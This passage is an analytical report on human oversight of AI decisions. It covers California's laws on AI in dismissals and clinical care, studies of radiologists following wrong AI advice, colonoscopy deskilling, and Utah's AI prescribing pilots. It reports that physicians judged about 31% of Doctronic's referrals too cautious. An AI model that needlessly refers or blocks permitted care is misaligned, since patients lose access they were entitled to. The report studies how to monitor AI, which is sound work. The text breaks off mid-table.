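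*Innovating with Generative AI* recommends withholding the AI's rationale altogether when people screen ideas. But a manager under SB 947 eventually needs some explanation of the output, or she can't tell whether it is incomplete or misleading. The same paper suggests having AI make the strongest case for an idea before people score it. In a dismissal, the software could make the best case for keeping the employee. It might have found Rosa's training shifts in the roster in a few seconds.

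Managers should have to give written reasons when they agree with the software as well as when they disagree. Polish counselors had to justify only their changes, so accepting the software's answer was always less work. If a manager had to explain why she agreed and name one piece of evidence that could have contradicted the score, she would at least have to look for that evidence. But a chatbot can write a plausible explanation in seconds, so employers should check the evidence and not just whether the form is complete.

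Employers could plant errors to test whether managers read the files. In the parole experiment, the researchers disguised attention checks as ordinary cases but replaced the candidate's details with instructions to answer a certain way. A participant who didn't read the case would probably answer wrongly. An employer could similarly create fictional employees with obviously mistaken recommendations, such as a penalty for idleness during approved leave. One manager may handle too few dismissals for a reliable estimate, but a large company could combine its managers' results. If they caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate would be 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. That rate would probably overstate how well managers catch real errors, because subtle ones are harder to catch.

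Companies could also audit real approvals by having someone outside the department reinvestigate a random sample, much as independent doctors could recheck insurers' refusals. The auditor would need to speak to the employee and her coworkers, because reading only the first reviewer's file would repeat Grant's mistake. If the audit found a mistake, the company could offer the employee her job back.

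SB 947 requires none of these methods, though its rule on the burden of proof gives employers a reason to keep records. The basic penalty is $500 per violation. If Lee's three hours cost the company $180 and the state caught one skipped review in ten, skipping a review would cost an average of $50 in penalties. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court, which could make a large employer more cautious. For a small employer, Grant's 15 minutes would cost less than either Lee's three hours or the average penalty, and would probably be legal.

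## Doctors and nurses: independent judgment and loss of skill

On 30 September 2026, the day he signed California's law on dismissals, Governor Newsom also signed AB 1979, which requires hospitals and clinics to let clinicians use their own judgment when AI advises them. He vetoed AB 2575 that day, which would have protected clinicians who used that judgment to overrule the AI.

### AB 1979 and the ability to judge

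AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. It reserves many tasks for humans without naming them. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a health facility, clinic or doctor's office may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law already requires a licensed person to perform, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. For example, a nursing home could not use an app to guide an unlicensed aide through an assessment that only a nurse may make.

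The word "independently" leaves room for human sign-off. If software interprets a scan and a radiologist approves the report, the software has arguably not acted independently. The act doesn't specify how closely she must look at the scan. But whenever AI informs a patient's diagnosis, treatment or timing of care, her employer must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment".

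The duty was stricter in earlier versions. The March version barred AI from "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment", according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill to keep decisions about patients "in the hands of licensed health care professionals", in the words of its fact sheet, *A.B. 1979* (2026). The California Hospital Association (2026) objected that hospitals use AI to detect cancer early and to warn staff when a patient is deteriorating. Its concern was reasonable, because reading a mammogram takes professional judgment, so the March wording might have banned software that helps radiologists do it.

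The April version allowed such software but prohibited clinical decisions based solely on its output. It also required a professional to exercise independent judgment when approving an AI-based decision, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The legislature later removed the ban on sole reliance and replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise", according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026).

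The second change makes a violation harder to prove. A radiologist who signs 300 AI-written reports a day without opening an image has not exercised her judgment, but she may have retained the ability to. A court could still decide that an impossible caseload takes that ability away, which would give the duty some force. Under the April wording, the unopened images would have been enough to prove a violation, whatever her caseload.

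Enforcement also weakened. Earlier versions put the duty in the law on health facilities, where a violation is generally a crime, but the enacted version put it in the Business and Professions Code. The state's medical boards can discipline a physician who violates it, and licensing boards can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practicing without a license. The injunction power fits a clinic whose software diagnoses patients by itself, but it doesn't obviously fit a hospital that pressures its nurses to accept AI recommendations, since the nurses are licensed. The act preserves any other remedies the boards have, but it sets no fine for such a hospital and gives its nurses no procedure for complaining.

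### AB 2575 and the cost of disagreeing

The California bill AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker providing direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," an AI system's output, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026). A worker who faced retaliation could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws.

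Suppose software warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the hospital's protocol calls for a large amount of intravenous fluid. The nurse knows that the patient's kidneys have failed and thinks the fluid could end up in his lungs. AB 1979 requires the hospital to take reasonable steps to preserve her ability to act on that knowledge. But if her manager counts overrides at her annual review, she has a reason to give the fluid anyway.

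Suppose that giving the fluid wrongly and withholding it wrongly would harm the patient equally. The nurse should then override the warning whenever she is more than 50% confident that it is wrong. But suppose also that a mistaken override would get her into three times as much trouble with her employer as a mistaken decision to comply. If she considers only the consequences for herself, she should override only when she is more than 75% confident, because at that point a 25% chance of the larger penalty equals a 75% chance of the smaller one. At 60% confidence she would follow a warning that she thinks is probably wrong. She has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but her employer has given her a reason not to use it.

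AB 2575 would have reduced this problem but not removed it. The word "solely" would have let a hospital defend itself by finding a second reason for disciplining the nurse. Workers would still have had to meet the normal standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures, except any that required them to defer to the AI. The bill protected reliance on AI as well as overrides, so it would also have barred retaliation against a nurse based solely on her accepting every warning without thinking.

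AB 2575's other main clause would have barred a defense that companies can use in lawsuits over faulty systems. A company that made or deployed such a system can argue that the clinician's failure to override it was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the legal link between the company's fault and the patient's injury. If the argument succeeds, the clinician becomes a moral crumple zone, left to take the blame alone. Under the clause, companies could still have argued that the clinician shared the blame. Clinicians would also have remained liable for their own negligence, because the clause didn't apply to malpractice suits against them.

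The Senate refused to pass the bill on 28 August, with 18 votes in favor and 10 against, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). It passed three days later after another amendment. An earlier version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized it, would also have required employers to give health workers information about the AI they used, but the final text does not. SB 503, which Newsom signed, partly fills that gap. It requires developers to tell hospitals and clinics how they tested a clinical system and what its limitations are, but the hospital doesn't necessarily have to pass this on to the nurse.

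Nonalgorithmic reports that Newsom objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise. The legislature had anticipated this objection. The bill stated that the commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, only why the employer had punished the worker. But the two questions are hard to separate. If a hospital claims that it fired a nurse for endangering a patient, the commissioner can hardly tell whether that was the real reason without asking whether the override was dangerous, which a medical or nursing board could have answered for her.

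Newsom did not discuss the clause on lawsuits in his message, so his stated reason would not apply to a bill containing only that clause. California already prohibits hospitals from punishing staff who report unsafe care. This may help a nurse who files a complaint about the sepsis software, but it is less useful to one who doesn't give the fluid and files no complaint.

Hospitals, doctors and insurers had opposed the bill, warning in a joint letter published by the California Hospital Association that it would give workers "unrestrained authority to override" AI and that this could harm patients. Sandy Reding, the president of the California Nurses Association, called nurses "the last line of defense for our patients" in a statement from National Nurses United. The final text was narrower than the letter warned, but the opponents were right that protecting overrides also protects bad ones,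 as with the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied. Nurses, however, can examine the patient, which gives them evidence that the software may lack.

*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for that year. Governor Newsom vetoed the other two, both of which would have protected health care workers.

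### Radiologists and wrong advice

Even a clinician who has nothing to fear from her employer may follow bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this on 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on the BI-RADS scale, a standard measure of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

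The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience. The last column below applies the error-rate formula to these results, using the main set's 30% rate of wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Implied error rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
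| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Experience helped, but even the best group accepted or failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. The two less experienced groups made more errors than the fictional AI they were supposed to check, because besides missing most of its wrong suggestions, they rejected about a fifth of its correct ones.

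The experiment compares good advice with bad advice and doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have read the mammograms alone. A system that is wrong 30% of the time is also far worse than a hospital would knowingly buy. If errors were rarer, radiologists would see fewer of them but would also have fewer chances to learn that the system makes them. A wrong BI-RADS rating is not always a serious mistake, because neighboring ratings can lead to the same care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, accounts for this by grouping ratings as benign, intermediate or malignant and counting an answer as correct if it falls in the right group.

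*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a newer experiment in which nine readers examined brain scans from 20 patients for aneurysms (dangerous bulges in a blood vessel), once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal 63% of the time on their own but only 23% when they saw the false finding. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

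Beginners were the most vulnerable in both experiments, but the results differ on whether long experience is enough protection. The aneurysm study is too small to settle that, with nine readers split among three levels of experience. A reader may also find it easier to dismiss a mark on a visible blood vessel than to reject an overall rating.

Doctors outside these specialties have made similar mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. In a pathology study, AI improved performance overall but misled readers on hard cases. Changing readers' attitudes may not help much either. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* describes a pilot study of mammography in which researchers tried to influence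 how radiologists thought about AI before they used it, but found no significant difference in their results. That result is discouraging because the EU's AI Act relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias.

### Polish colonoscopies without AI

In these experiments, doctors had the skill to judge an image but let a suggestion influence them. Using AI for a long time might also weaken that skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can analyze the video and mark possible growths on the screen.

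*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. It included only colonoscopies performed without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

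The obvious interpretation is that the doctors had come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. But the study is observational, so anything else that changed between the two periods it compares could also have contributed to the fall.

The patients may have been different. Older people and men have more adenomas, though the fall remained after the researchers allowed for age and sex. Doctors are unlikely to have saved their easier patients for colonoscopies without AI, because the date of the examination determined whether they used it.

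Workload is a more serious rival explanation. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including 734 done with AI. If the same doctors were that much busier, they may have hurried, with or without AI.

When doctors used AI, they found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, more than they found without AI in the same months but less than they had found without it before. If AI normally improves detection, as it did in most randomized trials, something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. It could have been the workload. It could also have been deskilling, because the software can mark only what the camera shows, and a doctor who withdraws the camera too quickly or doesn't look behind a fold may never get an adenoma on screen.

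Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took 2,000 procedures to build, so the doctors may have kept the skill but stopped making the effort. A lapse in attention might disappear after a few days without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining. Hospitals could find out which happened by switching the software off for a month and seeing whether detection recovered.

A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen hospitals first and at the others a year later. Researchers could then compare unaided colonoscopies at both groups in the same months, so seasons and national changes in workload would affect both alike.

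Even if AI caused the whole fall, hospitals might still be right to keep using it. Suppose that AI raises detection from 28% to 34% while unaided detection falls to 22%. If the software works on 95% of days, doctors find adenomas in an average of 33.4% of patients, compared with 28% before. Average detection would fall below 28% only if the software were unavailable on more than half of days. This calculation assumes that the doctor's weaker search doesn't also reduce detection with AI, and the Polish figures give some reason to doubt that assumption.

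### Trainees who start with AI

The Polish doctors had the skill before they began using AI. A doctor who trains with AI from the beginning may never learn to find an adenoma or judge a mammogram alone, and nobody would notice because there would be no earlier performance to compare with.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) rated mammograms, then reconsidered their ratings after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they gave a fairly even mix of reasons. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the AI.

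A resident who looks again and sees the missed spot may have learned something, much as some of the English tutors learned new questions from LearnLM. But if she becomes more confident because the AI's reading matches hers, she has learned nothing about mammograms. Both can happen to the same resident, so whether AI improves or weakens her skills probably depends on how her hospital has her use it.

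Language models could make it harder for clinicians to doubt AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured text may make an answer seem more reliable than it is, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. This is a particular concern for trainees, who are less able to tell a good explanation from one that is only well written.

These experiments each cover a single session. To find out whether trainees who use AI fail to acquire a skill, a medical school would have to assign some residents to train with AI and others without it, then test them all without AI a year or two later. Contractor and Reyes did something similar on a small scale with undergraduates, but waited only a week before the last test.

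AB 1979 doesn't address the problem. Its limits on AI don't prohibit trainees from using a tool in a supervised program while working toward a license. The exception makes sense in that future doctors need to practice with the tools they will use, and a supervisor is there to correct them. But inexperienced readers were the most easily misled in both experiments, and the act doesn't require training programs to teach or test any skill without AI.

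### What a second human reader costs

Rules that keep humans reading images also have a drawback, and breast screening now provides a good measure of it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

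Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

If 700 of every 100,000 women screened have a cancer that shows up either at screening or before the next screening, two radiologists would find about 517 of those cancers, and radiologists with AI would find about 564, or 47 more. Double reading of 100,000 mammograms takes 200,000 readings, so a 44% reduction saves 88,000. At 50 readings an hour, that is about 1,760 hours, or a year of full-time work for one radiologist, who could spend it on patients waiting for a diagnosis.

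The benefit to patients may be smaller than the number of extra cancers detected suggests. Some cancers found at screening grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating them can hurt patients needlessly. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better sign of what screening missed, and the evidence that AI reduces them is still uncertain. But the trial gives good reason to think that replacing the second reader with AI does no harm in most cases, and doing so may well save lives.

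The cost of a human reader rule therefore depends on how many readers it requires and whether they may use AI.

| Rule | Effect on the Swedish method |
|---|---|
| No AI in any task that takes professional judgment (AB 1979 in March 2026) | Probably bans it, losing both the extra cancers found and the saved work |
| Two humans must read every mammogram | Allows AI to mark suspicious areas, but loses the saved work |
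| One human must read every mammogram | Allows it |
| AI may not interpret a mammogram independently (AB 1979 as enacted) | Allows it |

Germany's national screening program has long required two doctors to read each mammogram independently, so that the second can catch cancers the first missed. Software can now do much of this work, but the requirement still takes time from doctors who are in short supply. A country that couldn't find enough of them might have to screen fewer women or make them wait longer for results.

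A rule requiring one human reader adds little work today because the Swedish method already satisfies it. It would add much more if software could safely clear the lowest-risk mammograms by itself. If a screening program could clear half its mammograms this way and miss no more cancers than a radiologist would, requiring a person to read them would add tens of thousands of readings a year without finding more cancers. Radiologists would also spend their days looking at almost entirely normal images, which makes it harder to stay alert for the few abnormal ones. Legislators could avoid this by letting a regulator approve unsupervised reading by software once a trial has shown it to be safe. AB 1979 has no such exception, though the legislature could amend the licensing laws on which its prohibition depends.

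The Swedish trial did not test how working with AI would affect the radiologists' skill. They had learned their work before AI was introduced, which may partly explain the trial's good results. A screening program staffed by people who had always worked with AI could do worse.

### Practice with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy was already a job for licensed doctors, and at the Polish centers a doctor held the camera in every procedure. If AI caused even part of the fall in detection, reserving the job for humans was not enough to preserve their skill. Similarly, a radiologist who spends all day confirming AI ratings gets little practice at rating scans independently.

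One existing rule comes closer to requiring practice. US federal regulations require physicians who interpret mammograms to have read at least 960 in the previous 24 months. Those who fall behind must read more under supervision before working alone again. Regulators recognized that licensed physicians can lose skill without practice, but they wrote the rule long before current AI, and it doesn't require physicians to read any mammograms unaided.

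A modest change would be to require that a tenth of them be done without AI, which is 96 in two years, or about one a week. That might be too few to maintain a difficult skill, and nobody seems to have established how many would be enough. Airlines have a similar problem with pilots who seldom fly by hand.

Radiologists can practice unaided on every image while patients still get the benefit of the AI. The radiologist reads the mammogram and records her rating before she sees the AI's. In Sweden, most of the saved work came from dropping the second reader, so having the remaining one read first would preserve much of the saving. It would also give the hospital two separate opinions to compare. The method has a limit, since some of the residents abandoned their first rating merely because they trusted the AI more. A hospital could ask anyone who changes a rating to point to the feature in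 the image that changed their mind.

Colonoscopy is harder, because the doctor searches while the camera moves and can't easily search twice. Hospitals could instead set aside days without AI. If AI raises detection from 28% to 34%, a center that turned it off for 100 of its 1,000 colonoscopies a year would miss adenomas in about six patients who would otherwise have had them removed. Patients should be told about these days and be able to refuse. The center would have to believe that working without AI prevented more misses than it caused, either by preparing doctors for days when the software fails or by making them search more carefully when it works.

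Practicing on recorded video avoids this trade-off for part of the skill. A doctor could watch an old colonoscopy without AI marks, note every growth she saw, and compare her notes with the findings. This doesn't affect any patient's care, and the center can include growths that the AI missed, which are the ones a human most needs to catch. Video doesn't let her practice moving the camera and deciding where to look, so she would still need a simulator or some real procedures without AI.

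Days without AI would also show whether skill is declining, but only if centers combine their results. If a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of 200 unaided colonoscopies, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, as large as the entire fall in Poland. With 2,000 colonoscopies from a group of doctors, the margin is about 2 points. A regulator could therefore ask each hospital network to report its unaided detection rate every year, and require more practice if the rate fell.

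## Prescribers: Utah's staged removal of physician approval

California's AB 1979 has no exception for software that proves safe enough to do a clinician's work alone. Utah can create such an exception for one product and a limited time. In 2026 its AI office did so for prescribing, which state law normally reserves for licensed professionals. A physician at first approves every prescription the AI recommends, later reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and eventually checks only a sample. Insurers and employers have to keep reviewing for as long as the law stands, but Utah stops requiring a physician to approve each prescription if the software proves safe enough.

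### How Utah suspends a rule

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company that thinks a state rule blocks a useful product can ask the office for "regulatory mitigation", which relaxes or suspends the rule for that product alone. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice or end it at any time for any reason.

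In return, the state gets evidence about whether to change the rule for everyone. Companies report to the office every month, and the office audits them and reports its findings to the legislature each year. The office had about 40 new proposals to evaluate by the time it prepared the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. The slides also raise the idea of a "digital residency", in which an AI system would earn a license under supervision, somewhat as a young doctor does.

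Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene.

### Renewals by Doctronic, acne creams by Nolla

Doctronic's AI has handled renewals since January 2026. A patient verifies her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a database for a more recent version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and any change in her health. It either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants and blood thinners.

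Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because its AI issues initial prescriptions. It covers adults with non-severe acne. The AI examines photographs of the face and structured clinical information, and can choose only from a short list of preapproved creams and other topical treatments.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's three stages. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla also has three stages.

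| What physicians do | Doctronic, as first agreed | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each prescription before the AI issues it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Review a sample | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | Some prescriptions, weekly |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's second stage as covering 500 patients, so it could run to the 600th patient. Physicians do the reviews in this stage daily, so a patient given the wrong cream should not wait long for a correction.

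The office has since tightened Doctronic's first stage. The earlier requirement of 250 patients across 190 drugs would have tested each drug little more than once on average. Each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to the next stage. The groups may still be too broad. The original drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding. If the groups follow those classes, 250 uneventful aspirin renewals could end prior physician approval for apixaban.

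Checks in the second stage may have become looser. The signed agreement requires Doctronic to check every case, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August that the company would check 10%.

The arguments for withdrawing approval are mostly about cost and access. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. The company charges $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on each case, each review costs $7.50, nearly twice the fee. A permanent sign-off rule would therefore make the service more expensive or the reviews very short. Prior approval is also likely to be most useful at the start, when nobody knows how often the system fails and reviewers expect to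 find mistakes.

### What a run of clean reviews proves

If physicians review 100 of Nolla's prescriptions and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be 1%. A system with that rate would make no serious errors in 100 cases about 37% of the time.

If *p* is the chance of a serious error in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

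*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The bound is about 3% for 100 cases and about 0.6% for 500. If the true error rate were above the bound, there would be less than a one in 20 chance of seeing no errors. At a 3% error rate, 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a seriously wrong prescription before a physician looked at it. That may be tolerable if the result is a badly inflamed face, but hardly if it is internal bleeding.

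The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only a share *d*, the bound rises to roughly 3/(*nd*).

| Reviews with no serious error found | Bound if reviewers notice all serious errors | If they notice half | If they notice 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

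Reviewers could quite possibly notice only half of the errors, given how many wrong suggestions experienced radiologists accepted in the mammography experiment. Reviewers of Doctronic's renewals also judge each case on the information the AI has gathered. If the AI failed to ask about swollen ankles, the physician may not know about them either, and both will approve the renewal. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) similarly objects that the system cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. For such errors, *d* could be close to zero, and no number of clean reviews would reveal them. Having a physician check the patient's own medical record or interview some patients again would be a much better test.

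The formula also requires someone to define a serious error in advance. It assumes that cases are independent and that future patients will resemble those in the test, so results from healthy 30-year-olds are weak evidence about 80-year-olds who take nine drugs.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications where it had been too cautious. That might help patients, but it would change which cases the AI approves, so the earlier reviews would no longer fully apply. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

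### Doctronic's first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarizes data the state released in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals too cautious.

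Out of 1,000 requests, this comes to 720 recommended renewals, of which a physician questioned about 65, and 280 referrals, about 87 of them unnecessary. The physicians were evidently reading the cases, since rubber-stamping everything would have produced 100% agreement. Judging the AI by how often physicians agree with it is therefore flawed, because less careful review raises its score and lets it work without them sooner.

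A second physician then reviewed the renewals the first had questioned. In 97% of all cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate, so the second physician must have agreed with the AI on about two-thirds of the questioned renewals. This step could only raise the approval figure, because the renewals the first physician had approved were not reviewed again. A second physician would probably have questioned some of those too.

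According to the state's slides, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, because doctors often renew prescriptions without talking to the patient, and it would be unfair to hold software to a higher standard than ordinary practice. It would be more useful to know how often the laboratory results that physicians asked for changed the decision. Prior approval was protecting patients if this happened often, and mostly adding delay if it was rare.

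Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, whose employer benefits when they agree with its software. The state has started an independent review. In August the pilot was still in its first stage, so no renewal had gone to a pharmacy without a physician's approval. The pilot's initial term ran until October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to extend it.

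The signed Doctronic agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but gives no passing score. A similar pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medications, requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's early results would have missed the first threshold by either the 91% or the 97% figure. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations before the pilot.

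About three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside security test found weaknesses that people deliberately manipulating the system might be able to exploit. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that the system had firm blocks against dispensing controlled substances. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

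### A physician's name on every prescription

Every prescription in the pilots is issued under a licensed physician's name, even if no physician has seen it. The office says this guarantees that someone is accountable, and adds that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched".

The Doctronic agreement is hard to reconcile with that. In it, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a provider merely because she is the named prescriber of a renewal, if she relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to the physician, who would otherwise risk her license over a decision she took no part in. But one of the main reasons for requiring a licensed person is that she has a license to lose, and under this agreement she doesn't risk it by being named on the prescription.

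Patients keep their right to sue. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or show that they can pay claims themselves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm that its AI causes. This places responsibility with the company, which designed the system and can change it. But a patient would still have to win in court. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company is liable in the way a prescribing doctor is, mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

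### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for immediate suspension, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused a day later. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that the pilot therefore already met the normal standard of care.

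That was a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it didn't address the objection to the later ones. The state has since formed a working group with the board, strengthened health record requirements and removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, argued in a June letter to the board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe to work independently, and that automation bias may affect the physicians who check it. It opposes autonomous renewals without both independently validated evidence of safety and effectiveness and "appropriate physician oversight". The demand for independent evidence is sound, since the table above shows how much depends on the quality of the reviewers. But if "appropriate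 physician oversight" means that a physician must approve every renewal, the conditions rule out autonomous renewals regardless of the evidence.

### When to bring approval back

Utah's office can change or cancel a pilot whenever it sees a risk, but the Doctronic agreement doesn't set a number of errors that would bring back prior physician approval. A limit set in advance would be harder for the company to dispute after an error, when it has customers to lose.

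If the AI plausibly caused even one death or serious injury, physician approval should be restored for that group of drugs until someone finds the reason. A single serious error in 500 reviews raises the upper bound on the rate of serious errors only from 0.6% to about 0.9%, but software can repeat the same mistake with every similar patient.

For less serious errors, the office could set a trigger that chance alone would rarely reach. Suppose it tolerates moderate errors in 0.5% of renewals. At that rate, it would expect one in a sample of 200 and would see four or more only about 2% of the time, so four would be a reasonable trigger. It would miss some real problems, since even a system with a 2% error rate would reach four in only 57% of such samples.

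A substantial change to the software should also restart the count, because small samples are slow to reveal new faults. If Doctronic handled 2,000 renewals a month and an update caused serious errors in 1% of them, 20 patients a month would be affected. A 5% sample would contain 100 renewals and have a 63% chance of including at least one error. If reviewers noticed only half of the errors, the chance of finding one would be 39%.

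Pharmacists may notice a problem sooner. They can refer any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician, and the company has to track how often they do. A sudden rise in referrals would justify restoring physician approval while the office investigated. If reviewers failed to spot dangerous renewals for fictional patients in a test, that would justify it too, because it would cast doubt on the clean reviews that had allowed the system to advance.

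Restoring approval also requires available physicians. Reviewing 2,000 renewals a month at three minutes each would take 100 hours, and a company that had stopped paying physicians for that time might have no one to do the reviews. The office could require each company to keep enough physicians under contract to resume full review within a day or two.

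## Drivers and pilots: who answers when automation fails

Utah agreed not to discipline physicians merely because their names are on prescriptions that an AI renewed. Arizona was less lenient with Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit in the driver's seat of a self-driving test car, watch the road and take over if the software failed. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself through Tempe when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

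### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was traveling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg. The driving system's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software repeatedly reclassified her, each time discarding its record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path.

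| Seconds before impact | What the software did | Where Vasquez was looking |
|---|---|---|
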